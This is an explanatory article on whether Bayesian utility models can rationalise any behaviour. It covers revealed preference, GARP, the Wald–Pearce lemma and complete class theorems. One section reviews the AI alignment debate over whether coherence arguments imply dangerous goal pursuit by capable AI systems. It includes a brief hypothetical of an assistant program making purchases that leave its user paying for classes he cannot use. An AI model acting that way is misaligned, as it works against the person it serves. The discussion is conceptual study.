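# Inferring an agent's rationality from its observed actions: can a Bayesian utility model rationalise any behaviour?

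## What does it mean to rationalise an agent's behaviour?

In decision theory and economics, to rationalise the behaviour of an agent, such as a shopper, a company, an animal or a machine, is to show that a rational agent could have behaved that way. An analyst observes what the agent does, but not what it knows, believes or wants, and looks for a combination of beliefs and wants that would make the observed actions sensible. In some settings, the analyst can find such a combination whatever the agent does, so calling the agent rational is uninformative. In others the search can fail, and a failure is evidence against something the analyst assumed. Whether it can fail depends mostly on what the analyst assumes at the start, especially about what the agent wants.

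"Rational" here means that an agent's beliefs, desires and choices cohere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents this as a minimal account of rationality, which doesn't require the beliefs to be reasonable or the desires to be good. A man who likes getting soaked, expects rain and leaves his umbrella at home for that reason is rational in this sense.

### A walk under an uncertain sky

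The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also uses the umbrella example. Someone planning a long walk has two possible actions, taking an umbrella or leaving it at home. There are two states, rain and no rain. A state is a fact about the world that affects how well things turn out and that the agent may not know. A utility function gives each combination of action and state a number, which is higher for results the agent likes better.

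| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

The umbrella is a nuisance to carry but keeps the walker dry, so taking it has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it has a utility of 10 on a dry day, the best result, and 0 on a wet day, the worst. She must choose before she knows the weather, so she compares the expected utility of each action, which is the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities of the states. If the probability of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. With these utilities, taking the umbrella is better only when the probability of rain is above one half.

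The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose that taking the umbrella is worth 4 in either state, while leaving it is worth 2 in the rain and 8 in the dry. The ranking of outcomes is the same as before, but at a 0.6 probability of rain, leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Taking it is better only if the probability of rain is above two-thirds. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, would change nothing, but changing the relative gaps between them can change which action is better. An analyst who claims to know an agent's utility function therefore claims to know how much more the agent likes one outcome than another, which is much more than knowing which it likes better.

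In the Bayesian model, the agent reaches the probability of 0.6 by updating a prior after receiving a signal. The prior gives the probability of each state before any information arrives. The signal can be anything that is more likely in one state than in another, such as a weather forecast or a neighbour in a raincoat. The information structure specifies how likely each signal is in each state and, if there are several signals, the order in which they arrive.

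Say the walker's prior for rain is 0.3, and the radio forecasts rain on 70 per cent of the days that turn out wet and on 20 per cent of the days that stay dry. Out of 100 mornings, 30 are wet, and 21 of those come with a forecast of rain. Another 70 are dry, and 14 of those come with a forecast of rain. She hears such a forecast on 35 mornings, 21 of them wet, so once she has heard it the probability of rain is 21/35, or 0.6. That is her posterior. After a forecast of dry weather her posterior for rain is 9/65, about 0.14. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, which in general form reads

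q(ω | s) = π(s | ω) p(ω) / Σ_ω′ π(s | ω′) p(ω′)

where ω is a state, s a signal, p the prior, π(s | ω) the probability of the signal in that state, and q the posterior. The denominator adds up the chances of getting that signal across all the states.

A strategy lists what the agent will do after each signal it might receive. With the utilities in the table, the walker's best strategy is to take the umbrella after a forecast of rain and leave it otherwise. Before she switches on the radio, this strategy has an expected utility of 7.35, compared with 7 for never taking the umbrella and 5 for always taking it.

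### What the analyst has to show

Suppose the analyst sees the walker carrying an umbrella on a day when the sky stays blue. He knows her utilities, but not her prior, whether she owns a radio, or what she heard on it. To rationalise her choice, he must specify a prior, an information structure, and a strategy that is optimal given the other two and leads her to carry the umbrella with positive probability.

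de Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, give the definition in this form. Write σ for the strategy and u(a, ω) for the utility of action a in state ω. The agent's expected utility is

U(σ, π, p) = Σ_ω p(ω) Σ_a Pr(a | ω) u(a, ω)

where Pr(a | ω) is the probability that the signals and the strategy together lead to action a when the state is ω. The triple (σ, π, p) rationalises an action if no other strategy achieves a higher U with the same π and p, and if an agent who follows σ takes that action with a probability above zero. The story about the radio meets both conditions, since it puts the umbrella in the walker's hand on 35 mornings in 100. So does a cruder story in which her prior for rain is 0.9 and she learns nothing before she leaves. The analyst needs only one story that works.

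This is a lenient standard. The probability of the observed action may be tiny, and the analyst may invent any forecasts. The choice of prior hardly matters either. As de Oliveira and Lamba point out, an early signal can move the agent from any prior that gives every state some chance to any other such prior, so all of them rationalise the same behaviour. The exception is a prior that gives some state zero probability, because no signal can then raise it. If a walker is certain that it will not rain, she stays certain whatever she hears, so no forecast can explain her umbrella.

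The same definition covers an action sequence, the ordered list of actions that one agent takes in one decision problem. A signal arrives before each action, and the strategy can use only the signals received so far. If the walker sets out with her umbrella, turns round after five minutes to drop it at home, and sets out again, she would have done better to leave it there from the start, whatever the weather. A second look at the sky can still explain her behaviour, but some sequences cannot be explained by any information.

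A rationalisation shows that the behaviour could have been rational, not that it was. The walker may carry an umbrella every day out of habit, and the story about the radio would still fit what the analyst saw. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, consider a fund manager or a public official who has to account for a set of decisions. They openly give her the benefit of the doubt, assuming that she is neither incompetent nor corrupt if some beliefs justify the decisions under the accepted utility function, and they do not test in their formal analysis whether those beliefs are plausible. They picture a debate in which the manager has to produce beliefs that fit all her decisions at once and a sceptic has to show that no such beliefs exist.

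The agent need not have calculated anything either. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1970) remarked that a falling apple follows a path that minimises a certain integral. (Gilboa's co-author is Larry Samuelson, a different economist.) Physicists find this description useful for prediction without concluding that the apple deliberates.

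### Three unknowns

An analyst who observes an action cannot see what the agent wants, what it believes, or how well it turns the two into choices. If a walker comes home drenched, she may mind getting wet less than the analyst supposed, she may have heard a forecast of sunshine, or she may have wanted to stay dry, expected rain, and forgotten her umbrella. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour call the procedure that turns an agent's wants into behaviour a "planner", even when it does this badly.

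What the analyst can learn about one of these unknowns depends on what he assumes about the others. Suppose he is sure that the walker chooses optimally, and he sees her take the umbrella. If he knows that her utilities favour taking it only when rain is at least two-thirds likely, he can conclude that she thought rain at least that likely. If he knows instead that her posterior was 0.6, he can conclude that those are not her utilities. If he knows neither, he learns only that her beliefs and utilities together made taking the umbrella optimal, and he cannot conclude even that if he doubts that she chooses optimally.

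Four exercises in the literature differ in which unknowns the analyst fixes.

| Exercise | What the agent wants | What it believes | How well it chooses | The analyst's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical revealed preference | Free, within a broad class of utility functions | Not at issue: the consumer knows what each purchase brings | Fixed: optimally | Does any one utility function fit all the choices? |
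| Tests with known utility | Fixed | Free: any prior, any information structure | Fixed: optimally, using Bayes' rule | Could any beliefs and information have led to these actions? |
| Inference of goals from assumed rationality | Free: this is what the analyst wants to find out | Fixed in some versions, free in others | Fixed: optimally | Which utility functions are compatible with the behaviour? |
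| Inference with everything free | Free | Free | Free: any planner | Does behaviour alone narrow down the goals at all? |

Classical revealed preference tests whether some utility function would make an agent's choices optimal, while tests with known utility take the utility function as given and check whether some beliefs would. *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, a survey by Echenique (2019), defines a set of purchases as rational relative to a class of utility functions if at least one function in the class makes every purchase optimal.

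The analyst can slightly loosen the assumption that preferences are known. If the agent is still learning its own tastes, the analyst can treat them as part of the state. If the agent knows some feature of its preferences that the analyst does not, such as how impatient it is, the analyst can leave that feature open and estimate it. De Oliveira and Lamba allow for both, but note that the model has no empirical content unless the analyst imposes some structure on preferences, because he imposes none on information.

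Analysts can also use the same method to infer an agent's goals. They assume the agent is rational and keep only the utility functions under which its behaviour makes sense. Economists call a quantity identified if only one value remains possible, and partially identified if a range does. Without assumptions about the agent's information, analysts can usually do no better than a range.

### Why ask what a theory rules out?

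The question is older than its Bayesian version. Samuelson recalled that before the mid-1930s, utility theory was close to becoming "a sterile tautology". Economists of the Austrian school insisted that people maximise their satisfaction. When challenged to define satisfaction, they replied that people would not have acted as they did unless doing so maximised it, which reduced the theory to the statement that people do what they do. Samuelson wanted hypotheses that prices and purchases could refute.

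Samuelson's answer, published in 1938, was revealed preference. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first, and that she should not reveal the opposite on another occasion. The programme was meant to free the theory of consumer choice from unobservable mental states, but according to Hands's history of the subject, *The Road to Rationalization*, economists never reached a consensus on the observable content of any version of the theory.

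The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* traces subjective expected utility, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, to work that Leonard Savage published in 1954, building on Bruno de Finetti and Frank Ramsey. Savage started with an agent's preferences among uncertain acts and derived from them both the agent's beliefs, as a probability for each state, and its wants, as a utility for each outcome. An analyst watching an agent act has to infer both from far less data.

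Samuelson's demand that utility theory have observable consequences applies to any claim that an agent maximises something. He complained that economists argued over whether corporations maximise profits without asking what observable difference it would make. One difference is that, under some regularity conditions, a firm that maximises profit buys less of an input when the price of that input alone goes up. Another is that if a rise in the price of fertiliser always leads the firm to buy more caviar, a rise in the price of caviar must lead it to buy more fertiliser. Few people would guess the second pattern, and a firm that broke it would not be maximising profit.

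Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010) formalise this idea in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*. They define a theory's empirical content as what remains after weakening the theory just enough that observations could refute every claim it makes. An observer cannot distinguish between two theories with the same content, however different their explanations. They also show that two hypotheses together can rule out observations that neither rules out alone, but only when at least one makes claims that no data could refute.

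Suppose the walker has a third action, carrying a leaking umbrella, worth 3 in the rain and 4 in the dry. The sound umbrella is worth 5 in both states, so no belief about the weather makes the leaking one the best choice. If she carries it anyway, she might be choosing badly, or she might be fond of it and the utility numbers are wrong. An analyst who sees her with it can therefore reject the combined assumption that she is rational and has these utilities, but can't tell which part is false. De Oliveira and Lamba test a joint hypothesis of this kind, Bayesian rationality combined with a particular utility function.

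## If the utility function is left free, can any behaviour be rationalised?

An analyst who may choose any utility function can rationalise whatever the agent does, without needing any account of what it knew. Suppose the walker decides three times on one outing whether to carry her umbrella or leave it at home. She sets out with it, takes it back, then returns to fetch it. Her action sequence is carry, leave, carry, one of eight possible sequences. At least three kinds of utility function make it optimal.

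A constant utility function assigns the same number, say 0, to all eight sequences, whether or not it rains. Every sequence then gives the walker the same expected utility, so carry, leave, carry is optimal, but so are the other seven. An analyst who adopts this function has no reason to expect one sequence over another.

He may think that indifference makes it too easy to count as rational, and require the observed sequence to be strictly better than the rest. He can meet that requirement by assigning a utility of 1 to carry, leave, carry and 0 to every other sequence. This function picks out a single sequence, but he could only write it down after watching her. If she had left the umbrella at home every time, he would have assigned the 1 to that sequence instead. The function also doesn't help him predict what she will do on her next outing, because he hasn't yet assigned utilities to her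 options for it.

A utility function over whole histories does the same for an agent that reacts to events. Let h stand for everything that has happened so far, including what the agent has seen and done, and suppose the agent follows some rule that picks an action after each h. The analyst defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the rule picks action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

and adds up the numbers over the outing. Say the walker's rule is to start with the umbrella, take it back if a neighbour waves, and fetch it if a dog barks. Following the rule earns 3 points and any departure from it loses at least one, so the rule is optimal whatever she believes about neighbours and dogs. But the function only copies the rule into another notation. To write it out in full, the analyst must already know what she would do after every possible history, which leaves him nothing to predict. If he has watched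 only one outing, he can fill in the remaining entries however he likes. Samuelson's complaint about the Austrian economists applies here too. (Leaving the planner free as well makes matters worse, because the analyst can then pair any behaviour with almost any goal.)

### Coherence and goals in AI alignment

Utility functions over histories became central to a dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers had reasoned from "coherence arguments", which are based on the idea that inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and pay a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers. A trader could collect three pennies from the agent and leave it with the fruit it started with. The researchers argued that a very capable AI system would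 not lose money like this, so it would behave as if it were maximising expected utility. They concluded that it would therefore pursue goals, and might do so dangerously.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that a system can maximise expected utility without pursuing goals in the ordinary sense. A reply, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces his argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. For example, if a robot only twitches, a utility function over histories can make each twitch optimal, yet the robot does not seem to be trying to bring anything about. Shah left the meaning of "goal-directed" to intuition, but other researchers have since tried to measure goal-directedness.

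Even circular trades can be rationalised this way. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an airline doesn't exploit a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, because she wanted to visit Paris. An agent that pays three pennies to get its apple back may likewise have wanted the trades themselves.

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but she disputes what Shah's readers took from it. She argues that a consideration can make some behaviour more likely even if it rules nothing out. She also separates looking coherent from being coherent. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes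 classes he cannot attend. Judged by its actions alone, the program might like accepting offers. But suppose it contains mechanisms that favour a membership, a better membership and more money for the user, and that weigh these differently from one offer to the next. Then the program, or whoever built it, has a reason to change those mechanisms, and the changed program will act differently. Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, because an agent that works for something one day and against it the next wastes effort.

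Grace's reply is plausible, but it depends on evidence that an analyst who sees only actions does not have. She compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are happy to sit and talk. In the other, one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, and only someone who knows what is happening inside would predict that the second will probably drive off. Grace does not claim that the pressure towards coherence is strong. Humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and a creature without anything like preferences may feel no such pressure. She also suggests that designers and selection processes could push a system towards coherence. That may well be right, but the argument then depends on an added assumption about what designers and selection processes favour.

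*There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step in the original argument. It argues that the theorems usually cited do not show that capable agents must be representable as expected utility maximisers.

### How finely may the analyst describe an outcome?

Philosophers and economists reached the same difficulty through transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) recounts an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest takes one of two items and leaves the other for the host. The guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely chooses the small apple over the big one. His choices form a circle, yet he seems sensible. The circle disappears once the analyst counts taking the big apple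 and leaving the small one as a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving the orange.

Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The guest's choices are inconsistent if he cares only about fruit, but not if he also cares about manners.

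The philosopher John Broome saw where this leads if the analyst may redescribe outcomes without limit. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out the general recipe. Someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The analyst splits A into "A when B is the alternative" and "A when C is the alternative", and obtains a ranking with no circle in it:

A rather than B, then B, then C, then A rather than C.

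The recipe works for any three options. Filipović applies it to Herb, an investor who wants only a high return but, because of odd feelings about each pairing, prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb looks irrational by his own standards, but the recipe still makes his preferences transitive.

Broome used the splitting of outcomes to attack the view, usually traced to David Hume, that rationality requires only that preferences fit together, and that no preference is irrational on its own. Decision theory often starts from a similar minimal account of rationality as coherence. If outcomes can be split at will, any pattern of choices counts as coherent, and the Humean has to accept it. As Mamou reports, Broome (1993) held in *Can a Humean be moderate?* that the Humean must either take that extreme position or stop being a Humean.

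Broome's own remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. If cowardice makes an evening at home worse, Maurice may split "home" into two outcomes. Herb has no comparable reason to split "Fiat". It is difficult, however, to decide which reasons count. Filipović imagines that Maurice instead says he would spend the evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having turned down the real ones. To decide whether he may split "home" for this reason, we must already know whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in the relevant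 way, which the rule was supposed to settle.

Dreier, in *Rational preference* (1996), wanted to leave such judgements to the agent. On Mamou's account, he would ask Maurice to compare mountaineering with "staying home when the alternative was Rome". Maurice can never face this choice, because the description of one option excludes the other. But if he sincerely prefers that version of staying home, he does care about the difference and his circle is rational. Mamou objects that the test can give the wrong answer. Suppose another agent, Mauricette, chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city, but home over Rome because a trip to Italy that she could have avoided makes her homesick. Her circle is as reasonable as Maurice's, but nothing in her story suggests that she would pass a test that compares only home and mountaineering.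 Dreier could widen the test to cover every such comparison, though Mamou thinks this asks too much of an agent with many options.

A more basic problem with Dreier's test is that nobody can act on a preference between options that can never be offered together, so an analyst who observes only actions would have to ask the agent and trust the answer. Filipović thinks the search for a general rule is futile and proposes to stop splitting outcomes and to treat transitivity as a requirement that holds only in some domains. Economists who test theories of consumption already do something similar. They decide in advance what a purchase consists of and test for consistency within that description.

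### What purchases can refute

In standard consumer theory, utility depends only on how much of each good the consumer gets. It may not depend on the date, the prices, or what else was in the shop, which excludes utility over histories. Economists add local non-satiation to exclude constant functions, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle of goods there is another the consumer likes better. These two restrictions still allow infinitely many utility functions, but they are enough to make the theory refutable.

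The bundle (2, 1) contains two units of the first good and one of the second, and prices are listed in the same order. At prices (2, 1), a buyer chooses (2, 1), which costs 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, when she could have had (1, 2) for 4. At prices (1, 2), she chooses (1, 2) for 5 when she could have had (2, 1) for 4. If her utility depends only on quantities and is locally non-satiated, there is always a slightly different bundle that she would like more. The first purchase then shows that she strictly prefers (2, 1) to (1, 2), because if she liked (1, 2) at least as much, she could have bought a slightly better bundle close to it without spending more than 5. The second purchase shows the opposite preference, so no such utility function fits both purchases.

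This pair of purchases violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids direct reversals of preference between two bundles. A longer cycle of preferences can satisfy the axiom. Suppose a shopper has 2 to spend each day and buys one piece of fruit.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Price of a cherry | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | Apple |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | Banana |
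| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | Cherry |

A shopper buys an apple on Monday when a banana is cheaper, a banana on Tuesday when a cherry is cheaper, and a cherry on Wednesday when an apple is cheaper. No two of these choices contradict each other, because the third fruit was too expensive each day, but together they form a cycle in which she prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such cycles of any length. It requires that if a chain of purchases reveals the first bundle to be at least as good as the last, no purchase reveals the last to be strictly better than the first.

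GARP turns out to be all that the theory implies. Sydney Afriat proved this in 1967, and Echenique states the theorem for a finite list of purchases x₁, …, x_K made at prices p₁, …, p_K. Each of the following holds exactly when the others do:

- Some locally non-satiated utility function makes every purchase optimal.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers V_k and λ_k, with every λ_k above zero, such that V_k ≤ V_j + λ_j p_j · (x_k − x_j) for every pair of purchases j and k.
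- Some utility function that is strictly increasing and concave makes every purchase optimal.

The cost of bundle x at prices p is p · x. V_k is the utility of the k-th purchase, and λ_k is roughly what one more unit of money would have been worth to the buyer at the time. For the buyer who switched between (2, 1) and (1, 2), the inequalities are V₁ ≤ V₂ − λ₂ and V₂ ≤ V₁ − λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≥ λ₁ + λ₂, which is impossible when both are positive.

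If she had bought (3, 1) at prices (1, 2) instead, the inequalities would have been V₁ ≤ V₂ − λ₂ and V₂ ≤ V₁ + 2λ₁. The values V₁ = 0, V₂ = 1 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy both. The analyst can then write down a utility function, using a formula that Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) give in a version that also covers budgets without straight edges. For quantities a and b it is

U(a, b) = min{2a + b − 5, a + 2b − 4}

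At prices (2, 1), a buyer with 5 to spend cannot push the first term above 0, and (2, 1) reaches 0. At prices (1, 2) she cannot push the second term above 1, and (3, 1) reaches 1. Both purchases are optimal. (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also show that a test for Bayesian agents who pay for information, with known utility, is a special case of the same kind of inequality.)

The theorem also shows that some features of a buyer's tastes cannot be tested from purchases alone. Concavity implies that a buyer likes a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of them, but no finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets can refute this without refuting utility maximisation altogether. The shopper's circle of fruit is a violation only because the analyst treats Monday's apple and Wednesday's apple as the same good. If he lets her tastes depend on the day, her choices are consistent with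 utility maximisation.

Narrower classes of utility function are easier to refute. Echenique considers a consumer whose utility is u(a) + u(b), with the same increasing, concave u for both goods. The goods could be money the consumer receives if it rains and money the consumer receives if it stays dry, where both are equally likely. Such a consumer never buys more of the more expensive good than of the cheaper one. Buying (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) would therefore refute this theory, since (1, 2) has the same utility and costs less.

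### How likely is a failure?

Passing a GARP test is little evidence of rationality if almost any buyer would pass. For example, if a buyer's income rises while prices stay the same, her old budget lies wholly inside the new one, so no pair of choices that spend all her income can violate GARP. In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by simulating buyers who choose at random from each budget and counting how often they fail.

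A random buyer with 5 to spend at prices (2, 1) takes between 0 and 2.5 units of good one, with every amount equally likely. A violation across the two budgets above requires each of her purchases to be affordable at the other prices. Her purchase at (2, 1) meets this condition when she takes at least 5/3 units of good one, which happens one time in three, and her purchase at (1, 2) meets it equally often. The chance of a violation is therefore 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, so a buyer with no preferences passes eight times in nine. Either purchase alone can refute the narrower theory with utility u(a) + u(b). A random buyer then fails five times in nine, so passing is stronger evidence against random choice. Random choice is only one form of irrational behaviour, though, and a test that detects random buyers may miss people who are irrational in some systematic way.

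Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, ask how much data an analyst needs before a theory could be refuted. They imagine Alice, who designs a questionnaire to support her theory of choice. Each question offers two options. Alice might pick questions that her theory can accommodate however people reply. The largest number of questions for which she can do this is the theory's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. If she asks more questions than that, at least one set of answers would refute her theory.

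If her theory says only that people have complete and transitive preferences, the dimension is infinite. She can ask a million questions without using the same option twice, so no circle can appear. Three questions about the same three fruits could still refute the theory. The size of an experiment is therefore never enough to reassure Bob, who also has to look at the questions.

The main results concern choices whose payoffs depend on an unknown state. Basu and Echenique fix the utility of each payoff and leave beliefs free, so their results are relevant to tests with known utility. For expected utility, the dimension grows only in proportion to the number of states. With ten states, eleven questions are enough for some pattern of answers to be inconsistent with every belief. The earlier umbrella example shows why so few are needed. The walker should take the umbrella only if the probability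 of rain is at least one half under the first set of utilities, and at least two-thirds under the second. If she had the same information in both cases, but left the umbrella in the first and took it in the second, no single belief about rain could explain her choices.

Theories that allow more complicated beliefs need far more data. In Choquet expected utility, the weights an agent puts on events need not add up as probabilities do, and the required number of questions grows exponentially with the number of states, exceeding 250 for ten states and 180,000 for twenty. In max–min expected utility, the agent considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. With three or more states, this model's dimension is infinite unless the analyst restricts the set of distributions.

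The dimension of a theory also matters for prediction. Basu and Echenique apply a machine learning result that an analyst can learn to predict an agent's choices reliably, from enough randomly drawn questions, only if the theory he fits has a finite dimension. If the dimension is infinite, he may fit every past choice and still predict new ones badly. Basu and Echenique also note that leaving the utility function free would raise the dimension of all three theories. Expected utility is easy to refute in their setting because the analyst already knows what each payoff is worth to the agent.

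## If the utility function is known, which single choices can no belief justify?

An analyst who knows the agent's utility function can rule out a one-off choice if and only if no belief about the state makes it optimal. As de Oliveira and Lamba explain, a signal matters only through the posterior it produces, and the agent picks whatever is best given that posterior. If an action is best for at least one belief, the analyst can rationalise it by making that belief the agent's prior and supposing that she learns nothing further.

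Suppose two teams, Red and Blue, are about to play a match that cannot end in a draw. The agent can bet on either team or take a safe option worth s.

| | Red wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10 | 0 |
| Bet B | 0 | 10 |
| Safe option | s | s |

If q is her probability that Red wins, bet A has an expected utility of 10q and bet B of 10(1 − q). When s is 6, the safe option is optimal if q is between 0.4 and 0.6, because neither bet is then worth more than 6. An analyst who sees her choose the safe option learns that q is in that range.

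When s is 4, no belief justifies the safe option. Bet A is worth more than 4 if q is above 0.4, and bet B is worth more than 4 if q is below 0.6. Every belief falls into at least one of these ranges, so at least one bet is always better than the safe option. Neither bet is better in both states, because each pays 0 if the wrong team wins. However, choosing between the bets with a fair coin toss gives an expected utility of 5 whoever wins. She doesn't need to toss the coin to beat the safe option, because under any belief the toss is worth the average of the two bets, so at least one bet is worth at least as much as the toss.

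The general result is the Wald–Pearce lemma. For finitely many actions and states, an action is best under no belief if and only if some lottery over the other actions has strictly higher expected utility in every state. The inequality must be strict because, if s is exactly 5, the coin toss has the same expected utility as the safe option, and an agent who thinks the teams are evenly matched may choose any of the three.

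The sizes of the utilities matter here too. Suppose the numbers in the table are pounds, s is £4, and the agent's utility is the square root of the money she receives. A winning bet then has a utility of about 3.16, the safe option 2, and the coin toss an expected utility of about 1.58. The safe option is therefore optimal for any q between about 0.37 and 0.63, so taking the £4 is a mistake only if the analyst is right about the agent's attitude to risk.

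### Why one lottery is enough

One half of the lemma is easy to prove. If a lottery beats an action in every state, it also beats that action on average under any belief. As with the coin toss, at least one action in the lottery must then beat the original action under that belief.

The other half is more surprising. If for every belief there is a better action, possibly a different one each time, then a single lottery is better for all beliefs. This kind of inference is usually invalid. For example, the fact that every lock has a key does not mean that one key opens every lock.

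De Oliveira and Lamba justify the step with an imaginary game between the agent and Nature. Let a be the action under scrutiny. The agent picks a lottery α over actions, Nature picks a belief q, and Nature pays the agent

G(α, q) = Σ_ω q(ω) [u(α, ω) − u(a, ω)]

which is the expected gain from playing α instead of a. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins the other loses.

1. Suppose that a is best for no belief. If Nature has to choose first, the agent can look at q and pick something better than a, so she wins a positive amount.
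2. Her winnings cannot shrink towards zero as Nature tries different beliefs. They vary continuously with q, and the set of beliefs is closed and bounded, so some belief is the best that Nature can do. Even there, she wins a positive amount.
3. The min–max theorem for zero-sum games states that the order of moves makes no difference when both sides may mix their options:

   min_q max_α G(α, q) = max_α min_q G(α, q)

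4. The agent can therefore choose first and still guarantee a positive gain. Her lottery beats a under every belief, including the beliefs that are certain of one state, so it beats a in every state.

In the betting example with s = 4, Nature does best by choosing q = 0.5, which limits the agent's gain to 1. The coin toss guarantees her the same gain. Without lotteries the step would fail, because neither bet alone guarantees her anything. With s = 6, Nature can again choose q = 0.5, and the agent can do no better than keep the safe option and gain nothing.

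### Rules that respond to data

Wald's complete class theorem extends the idea from single actions to decision rules, which assign an action to every observation the agent might make. Statisticians usually work with losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, and call a rule's expected loss in a given state its risk. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low in every state and lower in some state. A Bayes rule is one that minimises expected loss for some prior. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, give the standard form of the theorem, which states that every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules.

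With two states, the proof can be drawn. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the two states. Randomising between two rules gives the points on the line between them, so the points together fill a convex region. An admissible rule sits on the lower-left edge, where nothing can reduce one risk without increasing the other. A straight line can touch the region there without cutting into it. The line's slope gives a weight for each state, and these weights, scaled to add up to one, are the prior. Every other rule lies on or above the line, so none has a lower expected loss under that prior.

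The theorem requires the sets of states, actions and randomised rules to be compact, which for a set of numbers means closed and bounded. The loss must be lower semicontinuous, so that the loss of a limiting action never exceeds the limit of the losses leading to it. The set of achievable risks must also be closed. Without these conditions, rules could keep improving without ever reaching a best one. The analyst holds fixed the loss function and the probability of each observation in each state.

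The converse, that any choice optimal under some belief is admissible, needs an extra condition. Bet C pays 10 if Red wins and −1 if Blue wins. It is never better than bet A and sometimes worse, so it is inadmissible, but an agent who is certain that Red will win loses nothing by choosing it. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that, with finitely many states, a Bayes rule with finite expected loss is admissible if its prior gives every state a positive probability.

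Sometimes no belief can justify a rule, even though each action it prescribes could be justified by itself. The walker's radio forecasts rain on 70 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. Suppose she takes her umbrella after a dry forecast and leaves it at home after a forecast of rain. Some belief justifies each choice by itself, but her rule has an expected utility of 1.5 on wet days and 6 on dry days. Ignoring the radio and tossing a coin would give her more in both cases, 2.5 and 7.5, so no prior justifies her rule if she knows how reliable the radio is.

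The theorem also covers some agents who do not think in terms of probabilities. People who follow Wald's approach to statistical decisions always choose as if they were maximising expected utility, even though their preferences may conflict with expected utility theory (Kuzmics 2017, *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*). This holds even for Wald's minmax rule, which guards against the worst case. A minmax agent offered the two bets and a safe 4 will toss the coin if she can randomise, as an agent with a belief of one half might. If she cannot, she will take the safe 4, which no belief justifies.

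### Does some prior make any behaviour optimal?

Some neuroscientists have drawn a much stronger conclusion from the complete class theorem. They work on active inference, a theory in which the brain perceives and acts by approximate Bayesian inference. Parr, Rees and Friston (2018), in *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference*, write that there is always some prior belief under which an observed behaviour is Bayes-optimal. They can therefore describe neurological and psychiatric disorders as correct inference from priors that fit the world badly. For example, people who still feel an amputated limb receive no signals from it that could correct the prediction that it is there.

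Other accounts of the theorem in this literature differ in the conditions they keep:

- *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (2012) limits the claim to admissible rules, and says that each is optimal for at least one pair of prior and cost function, which need not be unique.
- Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, apply it to any behaviour that a loss function can describe.
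- Chamberlin (2023), in *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy*, applies it to "any behavior" and uses it to interpret the symptoms of psychotherapy clients.

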